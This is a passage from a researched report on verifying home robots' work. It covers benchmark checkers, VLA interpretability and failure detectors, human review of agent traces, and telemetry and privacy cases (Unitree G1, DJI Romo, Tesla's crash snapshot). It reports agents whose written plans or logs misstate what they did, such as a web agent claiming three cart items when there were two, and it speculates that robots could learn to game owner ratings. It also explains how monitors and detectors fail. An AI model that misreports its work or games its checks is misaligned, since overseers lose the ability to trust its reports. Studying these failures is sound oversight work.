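In 16 cases, the checker relied on an indirect signal, usually the command sent to the gripper, instead of the physical state. It could therefore record that a robot had placed a computer mouse on a stand while its gripper was still holding the mouse 21 centimetres above the stand. A home robot's log could contain the same mistake.

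Song's team repaired the checkers and used them to re-score existing robot policies. The repairs changed the verdict on up to 9.1% of a policy's runs but did not change the ranking of the policies on any of the three benchmarks. Results on individual tasks changed much more. One policy's success rate at pressing a bell fell from 95% to 20%, because the original checker had counted runs as successes when the gripper stopped just above the bell. On RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo, the team re-scored only tasks with known defects, so the effect on the full benchmarks is probably smaller.

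The audit did not cover RUIBench or CodeActionBench, whose false-claim rates also depend on scoring programs. If those programs rejected some correct work, a few true claims would count as false. Errors on the scale that Song and colleagues found could shift the rates by several points but could not explain rates of 71% or 82%.

Three of the repairs would also suit a home robot. Its software should measure the physical result instead of the command, test everything the owner asked for and nothing else, and wait to see whether the result lasts. The repaired checkers count a result as a success only if it lasts for one second. One of the original checkers had accepted a stack of three blocks that began to fall within 60 milliseconds.

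### What makes a check independent

A check can be only partly independent of the robot. Thea's evaluator makes its own judgement without using the agent's account, but it relies on the same robot's cameras. If a hand blocks the view, the agent and the evaluator both lose the same evidence.

A different kind of sensor is useful when the robot's own sensors would give the same reading for success and failure, as when a peg rests beside its socket instead of in it. A different viewpoint guards against blocked views and false impressions of depth. Neither helps much if the person or model interpreting the evidence assumes that the task succeeded.

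Adding a second model provides less protection than it seems to. The judges in FailBench often made different mistakes, so Navasardyan and colleagues tried a majority vote among the best three. The vote scored 0.78, against 0.76 for the best single judge. It should have scored roughly 0.82 if the judges' errors had been independent. But the judges all used the same recordings, so they shared any gaps in the evidence, and they may also have shared a bias toward judging attempts successful.

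Who owns the camera matters most in a dispute. Cruise's car recorded its collision from several angles, but the company decided who received the video and when. A household's own camera can preserve evidence that the maker doesn't control, though the maker can still withhold its own records.

More independent checks usually take more money or time. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reviews about 150 ways of checking robots and concludes that the checks that need the fewest resources and run most often tend to be the least credible. Signals from inside the robot's own model, including those that detectors read from its activations, take almost no resources to collect. But they measure whether the behaviour is reliable by the model's own standards, so a failure that the model doesn't detect can still score well. A person's judgement is closer to what the owner wanted, but it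 is too expensive to use after every movement.

A check can also become less useful once a robot has trained to pass it, as happened with the 2017 hand. A robot that learned from owners' ratings might learn to make a room look tidy from the doorway. Wan and colleagues propose testing each trained robot with a panel of judges that played no part in its training, and reporting how many of its accepted attempts the panel rejects. They found no robot study that measured how much training against a learned judge widens the gap between the judge's scores and real success.

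### What a household could add

The best way to check a home robot's work depends on the chore. If the result is easy to define, a simple sensor can be more reliable than a camera, and it usually reveals less about the people in the home.

| Addition | What it could confirm | What it would reveal about the household |
|---|---|---|
| Switch on a fridge door | The robot closed the door | When anyone opens the fridge |
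| Scale under a pet's bowl | The bowl contains about the right weight | Feeding times |
| Power meter on a washing machine | The machine ran | When people do laundry |
| Fixed camera facing a worktop | The robot put the dishes away | Anyone or anything in view |

These sensors are easy to interpret because each detects one narrow condition, but for the same reason they can miss an unfinished job. The switch can show that the fridge is shut while the milk is still on the table, just as a benchmark checker can test one condition and leave out another. An owner would have to decide what counts as finishing the job before choosing a sensor.

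A camera can check more chores, but it does not have to record all day. It could take two pictures a few seconds apart when the robot reports that it has finished, show them to the owner, and then delete them. Pointing it at a shelf or a sink would keep most people out of view. The owner could look at the pictures without sending them to anyone, including the robot's maker.

Automatic judging makes it harder to keep camera pictures at home. A small model could judge them there on cheap hardware, but the smallest one in FailBench scored only 0.53, barely better than guessing. Gemma-4-31B, which anyone can download, scored 0.75, close to the best judge in the test, but it needs a much more powerful computer. A household without one would have to accept a weaker judge, send pictures to an outside service or check them itself.

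A sensor that measures only one thing may be worth buying to catch dangerous mistakes, even if the owner checks everything else by eye. A temperature sensor above the stove could warn of a pan left on the heat without recording anyone in the kitchen. It should send its alarm directly to the owner's phone, so that the warning doesn't depend on the robot's software detecting the danger.

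## Reading a learned robot policy from the inside

Cameras and door switches can show what a robot did to a room. An engineer at the robot's maker can also examine the computation between the camera image and the movement. The vision-language-action model (VLA) that produced the movement is stored on the company's computers, so the engineer can run it again on the same images. The engineer can read every number the model computes and change some of them to see how the arm would have moved instead, but it is hard to work out what the numbers mean.

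| What the engineer can inspect | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor inputs: images, joint readings, the instruction | Whether the cup was in view, and which instruction the model received | Whether the model used either |
| Activations: the numbers that each layer of the network computes | What information is present at that moment | Which of it affects the movement, unless the engineer changes it and runs the model again |
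| A written plan, in models that produce one | Which step the model put into words | Whether the movement depended on those words |
| Output movements | What the model commanded the arm to do | Why, and whether the arm managed it |

Many VLAs write no plan, so for them the engineer has only activations to explain how an image led to a movement.

### Plans that the arm does not carry out

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, trained a VLA that writes out all the steps of the task, the steps already done and the next one before it moves. In one example, the instruction is to put the alphabet soup and the butter in a basket. The model correctly writes that it must pick up the soup, but the arm then grasps the cream cheese instead.

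On one set of familiar simulated tasks, the robot's written plans were always right, and most failures came from its movements. An engineer who read only the text of a failed run would probably have found nothing wrong.

Wu's team used the plan to screen movements before the robot made them:

1. The model writes the next step.
2. It generates ten candidate movement sequences for that step, which differ because the model has some randomness in it.
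3. A simulator plays each sequence through to its end.
4. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compares images of the result with the written step and answers yes or no.
5. The robot carries out the first sequence that gets a yes.

With the largest training set, the check raised success from 89% to 97% on familiar tasks and from 38% to 53% on new combinations of familiar steps. It also raised success from 25% to 45% when the team changed the background and camera angle.

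These gains depend on a perfect preview of each movement, which was available because all the tests took place in simulation. Once GPT-4o approved a sequence, the software set the scene to the end state of that simulated attempt. In effect, the robot tried each step up to ten times in exact copies of the kitchen and kept an attempt that looked right. A real robot would have to predict the results with a learned world model or a digital copy of the room, and any error in the prediction could lead GPT-4o to approve a bad movement. GPT-4o also took 7 to 10 seconds per answer and sometimes misjudged whether the gripper was holding the object.

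The check does not test whether the plan is right, so a movement that faithfully carries out a wrong plan passes. It might still provide a useful warning when none of the ten candidates matches the plan, because the robot then has a good reason to ask for help before it touches anything. Wu's team did not test this use.

### Whether the text explains the movement

A robot's plan can match its movement without having caused it. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the model's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects the process that produced the action. They used recorded scenes to study driving models, not home robots. Their model writes a description of the scene, a justification and a named manoeuvre, then outputs a path.

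They checked five links in that chain. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether each link was consistent, and agreed with the majority of four human annotators about 90% of the time. The table gives results for roughly 20,000 scenes from German roads, before and after the team trained the model specifically for consistency.

| Link | Consistent before | Consistent after |
|---|---|---|
| Camera image to scene description | 48.0% | 69.2% |
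| Scene description to justification | 68.5% | 86.4% |
| Justification to named manoeuvre | 95.1% | 97.3% |
| Named manoeuvre to path | 60.1% | 82.5% |
| Justification to path | 43.2% | 71.1% |
| All five at once | 27.7% | 61.4% |

The justification nearly always fitted the named manoeuvre, but the model did much worse at matching its text to the camera image or the path. Someone who reads only the text mainly sees the parts that agree with each other, so the text is more convincing than it should be.

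Some of the improvement may be an artefact, because the model may have partly learned to produce what Gemini rates highly. Gemini's labels trained the critic that rewarded the model for consistency, and Gemini also scored the final results.

An annotator compared 200 pairs of outputs from Alpamayo, NVIDIA's driving model, before and after reinforcement learning (training by reward). The driving paths often improved even where the model's explanation stayed the same or got worse.

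Foutter's team also used an image generator to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. They counted how often a model both mentioned the hazard and responded to it appropriately. Alpamayo did both in 4.6% of cases (about three scenes) and the team's own model in 7.6% (about five). In one scene with a cyclist, a comparison model wrote that it should slow down and then planned to speed up. None of the models had trained on generated images, so the low scores are weak evidence about real hazards, but the cyclist case is a clear example of a model's text contradicting its planned movement.

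A model that passed all five checks might still be computing its path directly from the image and writing a matching explanation alongside. To rule that out, an engineer would have to change the text of the explanation but not the image. If "keep lane" becomes "turn right" and the path still goes straight on, the text was not controlling the car. An engineer could test a kitchen robot the same way, by changing "soup" to "butter" while both are on the table. Foutter and colleagues consider such interventions impractical as a training target, but an engineer could run a few hundred of them on a finished model.

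### Finding "slow" among the activations

For a model that writes no plan, researchers have to start from the activations. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked at the feed-forward layers, which occur throughout the network. The output of such a layer is a weighted sum:

layer output = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₘwₘ

Each w is a fixed list of numbers learned in training, and can be treated as a direction. Each a is an activation, which depends on the current image and instruction and sets how strongly its direction counts. VLAs usually start as models that produce words, so researchers can calculate which words each direction makes more likely. For one direction in the language model underneath the VLA π0, the top words included "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys".

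Häon's team sampled ten directions from every layer and looked for a common theme among the top 30 words of each. They found one about as often after robot training as before it, even though the trained model outputs only movements.

A theme is only a hypothesis about what a direction does. To test it, the team picked groups of 10 or 20 directions whose words suggested "fast" or "slow" and held their activations at a set value while the model ran. In simulation, activating the "fast" groups moved the gripper 27.73% further on average than activating the "slow" groups, although the size of the effect varied widely between settings.

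The results on a real arm were mixed. Turning up the "low" directions made the arm carry a toy penguin along a lower path than usual, but turning up the "high" directions made little difference. The "slow" directions reduced the speed of the movements the model proposed, while the "fast" directions produced movements similar to the model's normal output. In the speed test, the arm executed only the normal movements, and the team recorded what the steered model would have done at each step. The test is therefore good evidence that steering affects the model's output, but weaker evidence that it could safely slow a robot during a task. Adding the word "slow" or "low" to the instruction had less effect than steering.

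Häon and colleagues warn that one group of directions can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck". A direction's meaning can also change between models and tasks, so an engineer can't list the meanings once and rely on that list after the next round of training.

### An object or a place

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) describes a vision-language-action model that reliably puts a can of soup in a basket. If someone moves the basket five centimetres to the left, the model puts the soup on the floor. It may have learned a path to a fixed location rather than anything about baskets.

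Steering one concept at a time can't settle this, because the object and its position always occurred together in training. Grant's team therefore replaced whole sets of activations. They recorded a model's activations during one task, then gave it a different scene and instruction. At every step, they overwrote the activations in the part that generates movement with the recorded ones. If the recording represented "pick up the soup", the robot should have looked for soup in the new scene, but if it represented a path, the robot should have repeated that path.

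The model π0.5 repeated the old path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. The rate was 57.0% for NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% for SmolVLA, a much smaller model. The measure compares the robot's movements with those of both tasks, so a figure near 50% means neither path dominated. On a real arm, the team moved the original object 10 to 15 centimetres after making the recording. In all 50 runs, the gripper closed where the object had been, on the wrong block if one was there and otherwise on nothing.

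The 99.6% is less surprising than it looks. The team overwrote layers 16 and 17, and the related model π0 has 18 layers. If π0.5 has the same structure, those layers are at or near the end, so replacing them is close to replacing the output. The result would then show that a fixed path is present by that stage, but not that the model had failed to locate the soup earlier. The misplaced basket is better evidence of the weakness, because nobody had tampered with the model. Grant's team also cite earlier tests in which slightly moving the objects cut the success rate to zero for two other VLAs and to 38% at best for π0.5.

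In their experiments with instructions, the activations of all five VLAs contained the instruction. Yet when one of them, OpenVLA-OFT, received an empty instruction, its success rate on one group of tasks fell only from 99.2% to 96.0%, because the scene alone showed what to do. On another group, where the scene left the goal open, it fell from 98.8% to 12.0%. An engineer who finds "soup" in the activations therefore knows that the word reached the model, but not that the arm is acting on it.

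Summarizing a model's activations can also discard information the model needs. Grant's team trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into features, only a few of them active at once, so that people can try to label them. When the team first averaged π0.5's activations over the 50 positions that encode a stretch of movement, the reconstruction still captured more than 95% of the variation, but feeding it back into the model cut the success rate from 89.9% to 3.3%. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) cites this loss as a finding about VLAs in general. But in the team's own results, averaging made no difference to SmolVLA, so a monitoring tool that works on one robot may need redesigning for another.

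### An alarm based on activations

If a policy's activations look different when a task is going wrong, an engineer may be able to detect the failure without knowing what the activations mean. *SAFE* (Gu and colleagues, 2025) presents a failure detector built on this idea. People label complete runs as successes or failures, without marking when something went wrong. A small network then learns to turn the activations in the VLA's last layer into a failure score at each step.

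When Gu's team plotted the activations of one model, failed runs from different tasks clustered in the same region, which they call the "failure zone". In one run, the activations entered that region when the robot dropped a pot.

The detector also worked on tasks it wasn't trained on. Averaged over four simulated tests, its two versions scored a random failed run above a random successful one 77% and 78% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the best alternative method gave 74%. This is useful but far from reliable, and a failure that leaves the activations looking normal won't raise the score.

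The detector also needs a threshold for sounding the alarm. Gu's team set it by conformal prediction, a statistical method that limits false alarms without assuming anything about the shape of the scores:

threshold at time t = average score of successful runs at time t + margin

Suppose an engineer has the average curve and 99 further successful runs, and will accept false alarms in 10% of successful runs. For each of the 99 runs, the engineer finds the furthest its score rose above the average, then uses the 90th smallest of these values as the margin. A new successful run is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so its chance of exceeding the margin is at most 10%.

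The argument works only if the new run is the same sort of run as the other 99, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. Runs in a cluttered kitchen at dusk may not meet this condition if the detector was calibrated in the maker's laboratory. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested the detector under such changes, including extra objects, different lighting and reworded instructions. They also built an improved version, of the same name, by adding deliberately altered runs to both training and calibration.

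The table shows their results on a real arm as F1 scores, which combine the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1.

| Robot model | SAFE | SAFECAST | An alarm on every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

SAFECAST beat SAFE on both models, but with π0, raising an alarm on every run scored higher than either. The way performance was measured partly explains this. More than half of these runs failed, which raises the score of a constant alarm, and the detectors' scores are averages over nine threshold settings, some of them poor. Still, Rajaprakash and colleagues' results give reason not to rely on a false-alarm limit after conditions have changed.

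A maker could recalibrate the detector in each home using runs that succeeded there, but someone would have to confirm those successes independently. If the maker relied on the robot's own reports of completion, the calibration would count some failures as successes and raise the threshold, so the alarm would miss more failures of the same kind.

### Why most alarms can be false

Most of a detector's alarms can be false even when the 10% limit is valid, because the limit applies to successful runs, and a good robot has many of those. Suppose a robot fails at 5% of its chores, and its detector catches 80% of failures and sounds a false alarm in 10% of successes. Out of 1,000 chores, 50 fail and the detector catches 40 of them. It also sounds an alarm in 95 of the 950 successes, so about 7 in 10 alarms are false. The last column shows the same detector on a robot that fails much more often.

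| Per 1,000 chores | Robot fails 5% of the time | Robot fails 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 40 | 240 |
| Failures missed | 10 | 60 |
| False alarms | 95 | 70 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 70% | 23% |

As the robot improves, each alarm is less likely to be real, so staff have more reason to dismiss the next one. False alarms also reduce privacy. If staff open the robot's camera after each alarm, they will look into a home where nothing was wrong 95 times out of every 135.

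A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more failures, and the right balance depends on the chore. If seven in ten alarms are false, that may be acceptable for a pan on a stove, provided a person can check in a few seconds, but intolerable for folded towels. The detector is still valuable to a fleet company because it can flag a robot that would never have asked for help.

### What reviewers miss in an agent's record

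After an alarm sounds, someone has to find out what happened, often from a trace, the record of an agent's steps and explanations. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people do this. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and eight people took part in both of the first two. The agent operated a web browser, not a robot.

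In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks and could watch, correct and review its work. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of the three reached the right total.

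In another task, an agent logged that it had added three items to a shopping cart, but the cart contained only two. The participant believed the log, though they could have opened the web page and checked the cart.

The second study compared different summaries of finished tasks. Participants who wrongly accepted an answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, though the list took them longer. The tasks differed between the designs, so the gap may not be entirely due to the summaries.

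The team built the list into a new interface and tested it on 12 new people. Those who caught an error took about 230 seconds on average, down from 271 with the old interface. Overall accuracy was 77%, up from 73%, a difference too small to mean much in a study of this size. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The green ticks in the new interface, some of them wrong, may have reassured them.

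These were small studies of text and screenshots, and engineers who review robot runs every day may do better. But their material will also be harder to review, because a robot's trace can include video, joint readings and thousands of small movements, and the room may have changed by the time anyone looks. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants particularly valued seeing the agent's assumptions. A robot's trace could include these too, for example that the robot assumed the owner meant the blue cup.

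### What is left for the owner

An owner normally cannot see the activations, the failure score or its threshold. If the app shows a written plan, it is most useful before the robot moves, when the owner can stop the robot from putting the wrong pan in the dishwasher. The plan is poor evidence afterwards of what the arm did.

But some of the researchers' tests need no special access. An owner can move the basket ten centimetres and see whether the robot still finds it. They can put the butter where the soup usually stands, ask for the soup, and see whether the robot goes for the soup or the usual spot. They can also reword a request or dim the lights, two of the changes that made SAFE's threshold unreliable. Plastic cups and closed packets are sensible objects to use in these tests.

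Home tests like these can reveal common faults but not rare ones. A robot that fails one time in four would still pass ten independent trials in a row about 6% of the time. For rarer failures, the owner would need the maker to report how many failures its detector misses, how many of its alarms are false, and whether it measured both in real homes or in its own laboratory. The owner would also have to repeat the tests after software updates.

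## Unitree's G1 and robot vacuums: data the owner does not see

The G1 is a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree. It has a depth camera, a lidar scanner, microphones and Wi-Fi, and its owner can check its status, temperatures and alarms in an app. In September 2025, the security researcher Víctor Mayoral-Vilches reported that the robot was also sending detailed data about itself to remote servers, and that he had found no sign that the owner was told.

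Mayoral-Vilches founded Alias Robotics, a robot-security company, and his report recommends the kind of AI security software the company develops. That is a reason to trust his measurements more than his conclusions, such as his description of the robot as a "trojan horse".

### What the G1 sent

Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, describes ten minutes of traffic that he captured on 9 September. The robot connected to two servers within five seconds of starting up and reconnected by itself after any interruption. Its settings called for a status report every 300 seconds. Each report took up about 4.5 kilobytes and included:

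- the charge, voltages and temperatures of the battery
- the tilt and heading of the body
- the position and temperature of the joint motors
- a list of the programs running on the robot
- processor load, memory and storage

The robot also used these connections to receive software updates and commands. Mayoral-Vilches found no privacy policy, no request for consent and no way to opt out. An owner could not easily stop the reports either, because the robot restarted the reporting program whenever someone shut it down and kept the program's settings in encrypted files.

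In the report's abstract, he also lists sound, pictures and maps of the surroundings among the data sent, but the messages he prints do not support that. The G1 did handle such data internally, and its microphones ran continuously with no light to show it. But Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) acknowledge in a shorter paper, *Cybersecurity AI*, that their limited inspection could not confirm that any of it left the robot.

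The amount of data is evidence that the robot was not streaming live video. According to the report, it sent 187,378 bytes to one server and 27,301 to the other, about 215 kilobytes in ten minutes. Even heavily compressed video would need many megabytes, and ordinary compressed speech would need about one megabyte. But a photograph would fit into 215 kilobytes, and a transcript of ten minutes' conversation would take only about 10 kilobytes.

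Both papers also give transmission rates of 1.03 and 0.39 megabits a second, which over ten minutes would add up to roughly 500 times the data counted, though the rates may describe short bursts. Even the amount counted is hard to explain, because two or three status reports account for less than 15 kilobytes of it. The robot may have reported more often than its settings indicate, or sent other data as well. The count also leaves out a third connection, which the robot's chat program kept open to another server.

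*Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, an assessment from CIIRC, an institute at the Czech Technical University, notes that nobody has yet replicated the findings at scale across versions of the G1's software. It also warns against dismissing status data as harmless. Over months, joint movements and distances travelled can reveal a household's routines and, indirectly, the layout of its rooms.

### Unitree's reply and later fixes

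On 29 September 2025, Unitree responded that its robots work offline by default and go online only when a customer connects them, according to Deep News' *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities* (2025). A connected robot may send basic information, such as its serial number and health status, to servers in Singapore or the customer's own country. Unitree said it collects no private or sensitive data without authorization, and promised to improve how it manages permissions.

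The two accounts of what the robot sends are closer than they first appear, because battery voltages and motor temperatures could reasonably count as health status, though a list of running programs is harder to call basic. The accounts do conflict on where the data goes. Mayoral-Vilches places the servers in China, while Unitree describes regional servers. The robot's settings contain one server address for China and a "global" one for everywhere else. That fits Unitree's description, but a server's name does not establish its location, and staff in one country can read data stored in another.

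Unitree appears to treat connecting the robot to the internet as permission to send basic data. An owner who connects it to install an update has agreed to the connection, but may not know that the robot also uses it to send regular reports on its joints.

Unitree does publish details for its Go2 robot dog. In the app's privacy policy, it lists the home's Wi-Fi name and password and a scan of nearby networks among the data it collects with the user's approval. Some of this is needed to pair the robot with the app, but it reveals considerably more than a serial number does.

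An older Unitree robot, the Go1 robot dog, had a fault that could let intruders control it and watch its video, Deep News reports. Unitree blamed hackers. It said its newer models were unaffected, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025).

It is unclear whether Unitree has changed the G1's telemetry. In its September statement, quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), the company said it had fixed most of the "security vulnerabilities and network-related issues". That could include the telemetry, but Unitree may have meant a more urgent flaw, disclosed by other researchers nine days earlier, that let outsiders take over several of its models. In July 2026, Unitree fixed a flaw in its cloud service that could have given one owner access to another's G1, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1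 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). As of late August, two other flaws still had no confirmed fix.

### Images and sound from robot vacuums

In early 2026, Sammy Azdoufal was trying to drive his DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller when his home-made app connected to about 7,000 other people's vacuums in more than 20 countries. He could see floor plans, watch live camera pictures with sound, and control many of the machines, according to Business Standard's *DJI Romo security flaw exposed thousands of homes to remote access* (2026), which relays reporting by The Verge. DJI's servers did not restrict each user to their own device.

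Azdoufal told DJI about the flaw. SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* reports that the company said it had already been working on a fix, and that he was later told of a $30,000 reward. DJI fixed the main fault on its servers, so owners did not have to do anything. But TechRadar's *DIY hack exposes massive flaw in DJI Romo vacuums* notes that other problems remained at the time, including a way to view video without the security PIN meant to protect it.

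The owners had little chance of noticing. The encryption between the vacuums and DJI was sound, and pictures would have gone to the company's servers whether they were meant for the owner's phone or a stranger. The only clue at home might have been a burst of outgoing data when nobody had the app open. Only DJI could have checked who was receiving the pictures.

Images can also leak after the company has legitimately received them. In December 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that pictures from iRobot's test vacuums had reached data labellers, who mark up images for training AI, and had then ended up on the internet. The case is old and involved test units, so it is poor evidence of what iRobot's ordinary customers should expect. It is still relevant to newer robots because a maker that trains its software on pictures from homes may need people to look at them. A household that monitored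 its network perfectly could see the pictures go to the maker, but not who opened them afterwards.

### What an owner can establish alone

A home router, or a small computer attached to it, can record which servers a robot contacts, when, and how much it sends, but encryption hides the content. Mayoral-Vilches could read the G1's reports because he captured them inside the robot before it encrypted them. Most owners could see only small bursts of data going to an unfamiliar address. At the rate he counted, these would add up to about 31 megabytes a day, roughly as much as streaming a minute of high-definition film.

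Owners can learn more by changing one thing at a time. They could record an hour of network traffic with the robot idle in a silent room, then another hour with a radio playing beside it. If the robot sent much more data with the radio on, it would probably be sending sound or something derived from sound. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that it isn't sending audio data, because the robot could send a short transcript, or save a recording and upload it overnight. Owners can test a camera the same way, with the lens covered and then uncovered.

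Blocking the robot's access to something is more conclusive than watching what it sends, but usually makes the robot less useful.

| Measure | What it prevents | What can still happen | What the owner may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering a camera | New pictures from that camera | The robot sends sound, lidar maps or status data | Navigation and object recognition |
| Putting the robot on a separate Wi-Fi network | Contact with the home's other devices through the main network | The robot sends anything to its maker | Control from a phone on the main network |
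| Blocking known servers at the router | Direct contact with those servers | The robot uses other servers | Updates, remote control or the whole robot |
| Keeping the robot offline | All sending while it is offline | The robot stores data and sends it when someone reconnects it | Every function that needs the internet |

None of these router measures works on a robot with its own mobile connection, such as NEO. An owner who wants to keep such a robot offline needs a setting for that and has to trust that it works.

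An owner who blocked the server receiving the G1's status reports could also have lost security updates. The robot's update program used that same server in one of Mayoral-Vilches' recordings, though it used a different one in another. Unitree planned to deliver its fixes as updates, so someone who disconnected a G1 to protect their privacy might have kept a robot that a person nearby could take over by Bluetooth.

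TechRadar reports that the owner of another vacuum, the iLife A11, discovered it was continuously sending logs to its maker and blocked them on his network, after which the company disabled the vacuum remotely. He later got it working again without the company's servers, so it did not need the connection to clean. Most owners could not have made that repair and would have had to choose between sending the logs and having no vacuum.

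For organisations, CIIRC CTU recommends a separate network with a firewall that allows only approved connections, and a central record of the robot's traffic. It considers keeping the robot offline the strongest protection against data leaks, though the robot then loses updates, remote management and some AI functions. A company with a network administrator can manage this, but it is a lot of work for someone who bought a robot to save time on housework.

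### The case for telemetry

Makers have good reasons to collect some of this data. A battery cell that drifts from the others, or a knee motor that runs hotter each week, may be an early sign of a fault the owner would not notice. Makers can also use data from thousands of robots to detect that a new software version makes robots fall more often, and to identify which customers to warn. If an accident badly damages a robot, a copy of its data stored elsewhere may be the only one left.

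These reasons justify some kinds of data better than others. Reports every five minutes are frequent enough to track battery wear, but a fall takes about a second and would usually happen between them. The position of each joint at an arbitrary moment has little obvious value for maintenance. The reports also don't need to be secret, since a failing battery cell is just as easy to detect when the owner knows about them.

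Boston Dynamics, an American company, gives the owners of its robot dog Spot much more information. Its *Spot Privacy Notice* of January 2026 separates routine performance metrics from detailed service logs. The metrics include the robot's serial number, how far it has walked, how often it has fallen or collided with something, and general information about its maps. Spot sends them automatically when it is online. Owners can read them on the robot's tablet, and can switch them off on the Enterprise version but not on the Explorer version.

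The service logs contain raw sensor data and may include images and sound. Boston Dynamics lets the owner decide whether to send the logs and whether they include images, and says it deletes them after six months unless it still needs them. It encrypts the logs so that only its staff can read them, because they contain details of the robot's internal systems. Owners can therefore inspect only the data that isn't sensitive. The company advises owners to send only images and sound they are comfortable sharing with its engineers, but this is difficult to judge when they can't open the file.

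The notice is a company's description of its own practice, and Spot is mainly a workplace robot whose buyers can negotiate. It does show that a maker can collect fault data and still tell owners what it takes. A home robot could go one step further by keeping a readable copy of every message it sends, images included, for the owner to compare with the volume recorded at the router. (European law gives owners some rights to a product's data, as a later section explains.)

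### How people judge a robot that films in secret

In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) asked 498 people online to judge one of three short stories. In one, a traveller called Alex rents a house where the cleaning robot seems to have no other abilities. Alex doesn't know that it records video as it works. The researchers call this hidden state deception, in which a robot's design conceals something it can do. In the other stories, a care robot tells a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her dead husband will be home soon, and a robot in a shop complains that it will be sore after carrying a couch.

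| Story | Approval (−100 to 100) | Deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Called it deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning robot films in secret | −74.6 | 78.3 | 117 of 161 |
| Robot pretends it will be sore | −39.3 | 60.4 | 92 of 166 |
| Care robot lies about the husband | 22.7 | 62.4 | 93 of 169 |

People objected most to the robot that filmed, although it did not lie. Fifty-eight participants said nothing could justify the filming. The story mentions recent robberies in the area, and 23 participants suggested security as a justification. Another 15 thought the video might be for checking the cleaning, a reason a maker might also give for collecting telemetry.

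The survey can't show how much of this disapproval concerns robots, because none of its stories has an ordinary hidden camera in the rented house, which might have been just as unpopular. Only 97 of the 161 participants explicitly named the recording when the researchers asked which behaviour they had been judging. The G1's case also differs from Alex's, because anyone can see that the G1 has a camera, but its owner doesn't know where its data goes.

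When Rosero and colleagues asked who besides the robot had been deceptive, 111 participants named the owner or manager of the house, and only 16 named the robot's programmer or creator. In their abstract, however, the researchers report that people attributed the hidden filming more to the robot's designers than to the robot.

That is a reasonable answer to a story in which the landlord presumably knew about the camera. But the person who puts a robot like the Romo in a house may know no more than the guests do about who is watching. If pictures of a guest leaked, the guest would probably still blame the host first, and the host would need the maker's records to show who had seen the pictures.

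## Benavides v. Tesla and the proposal for a robot flight recorder

A manufacturer's records matter most when its machine has hurt someone. In Benavides v. Tesla, a lawsuit over a fatal crash in Florida, the best evidence was a file the car sent to Tesla moments after the collision. Tesla said for years that it did not have the file, but the victims' lawyers recovered it from a damaged computer the police had kept.

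### The crash and the missing snapshot

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to supervise it. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour (100 km/h) and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder (Insurance Journal, 2026). Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

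The car saved a "collision snapshot", a file showing what its cameras had detected before the impact. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, Thadani and Siddiqui's report for *The Washington Post*, traces the file's history through court documents and testimony. The car uploaded the snapshot automatically, and Tesla's server confirmed that it had arrived. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely do. A Tesla engineer testified that someone at the company had probably also deleted the copy in the central database.

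About two months later, David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. One ran the central screen, and the other, the Autopilot computer, held the snapshot. A technician copied some data onto Riso's thumb drive and told him it was corrupted. The technician later said that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence against it, and acknowledged that the computer had transmitted data during the visit. Switching the computer on could start a software update, which might overwrite a file already marked for deletion.

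By 2024 the plaintiffs were preparing for trial without the snapshot. In a last attempt to find it, they got the computers back from the highway patrol and brought in a hacker known as greentheonly, who had spent years recovering data from wrecked Teslas. Tesla suggested powering up the Autopilot computer, but he strongly opposed this. After the two sides agreed on terms, he searched a forensic copy of the computer's contents that October. Within minutes he found the snapshot data and confirmation that Tesla had received it on the night of the crash.

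### What the snapshot showed

The car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet (52 metres) ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet (35 metres). At 62 miles an hour, it would cover those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. Its software was planning a path through the parked vehicle.

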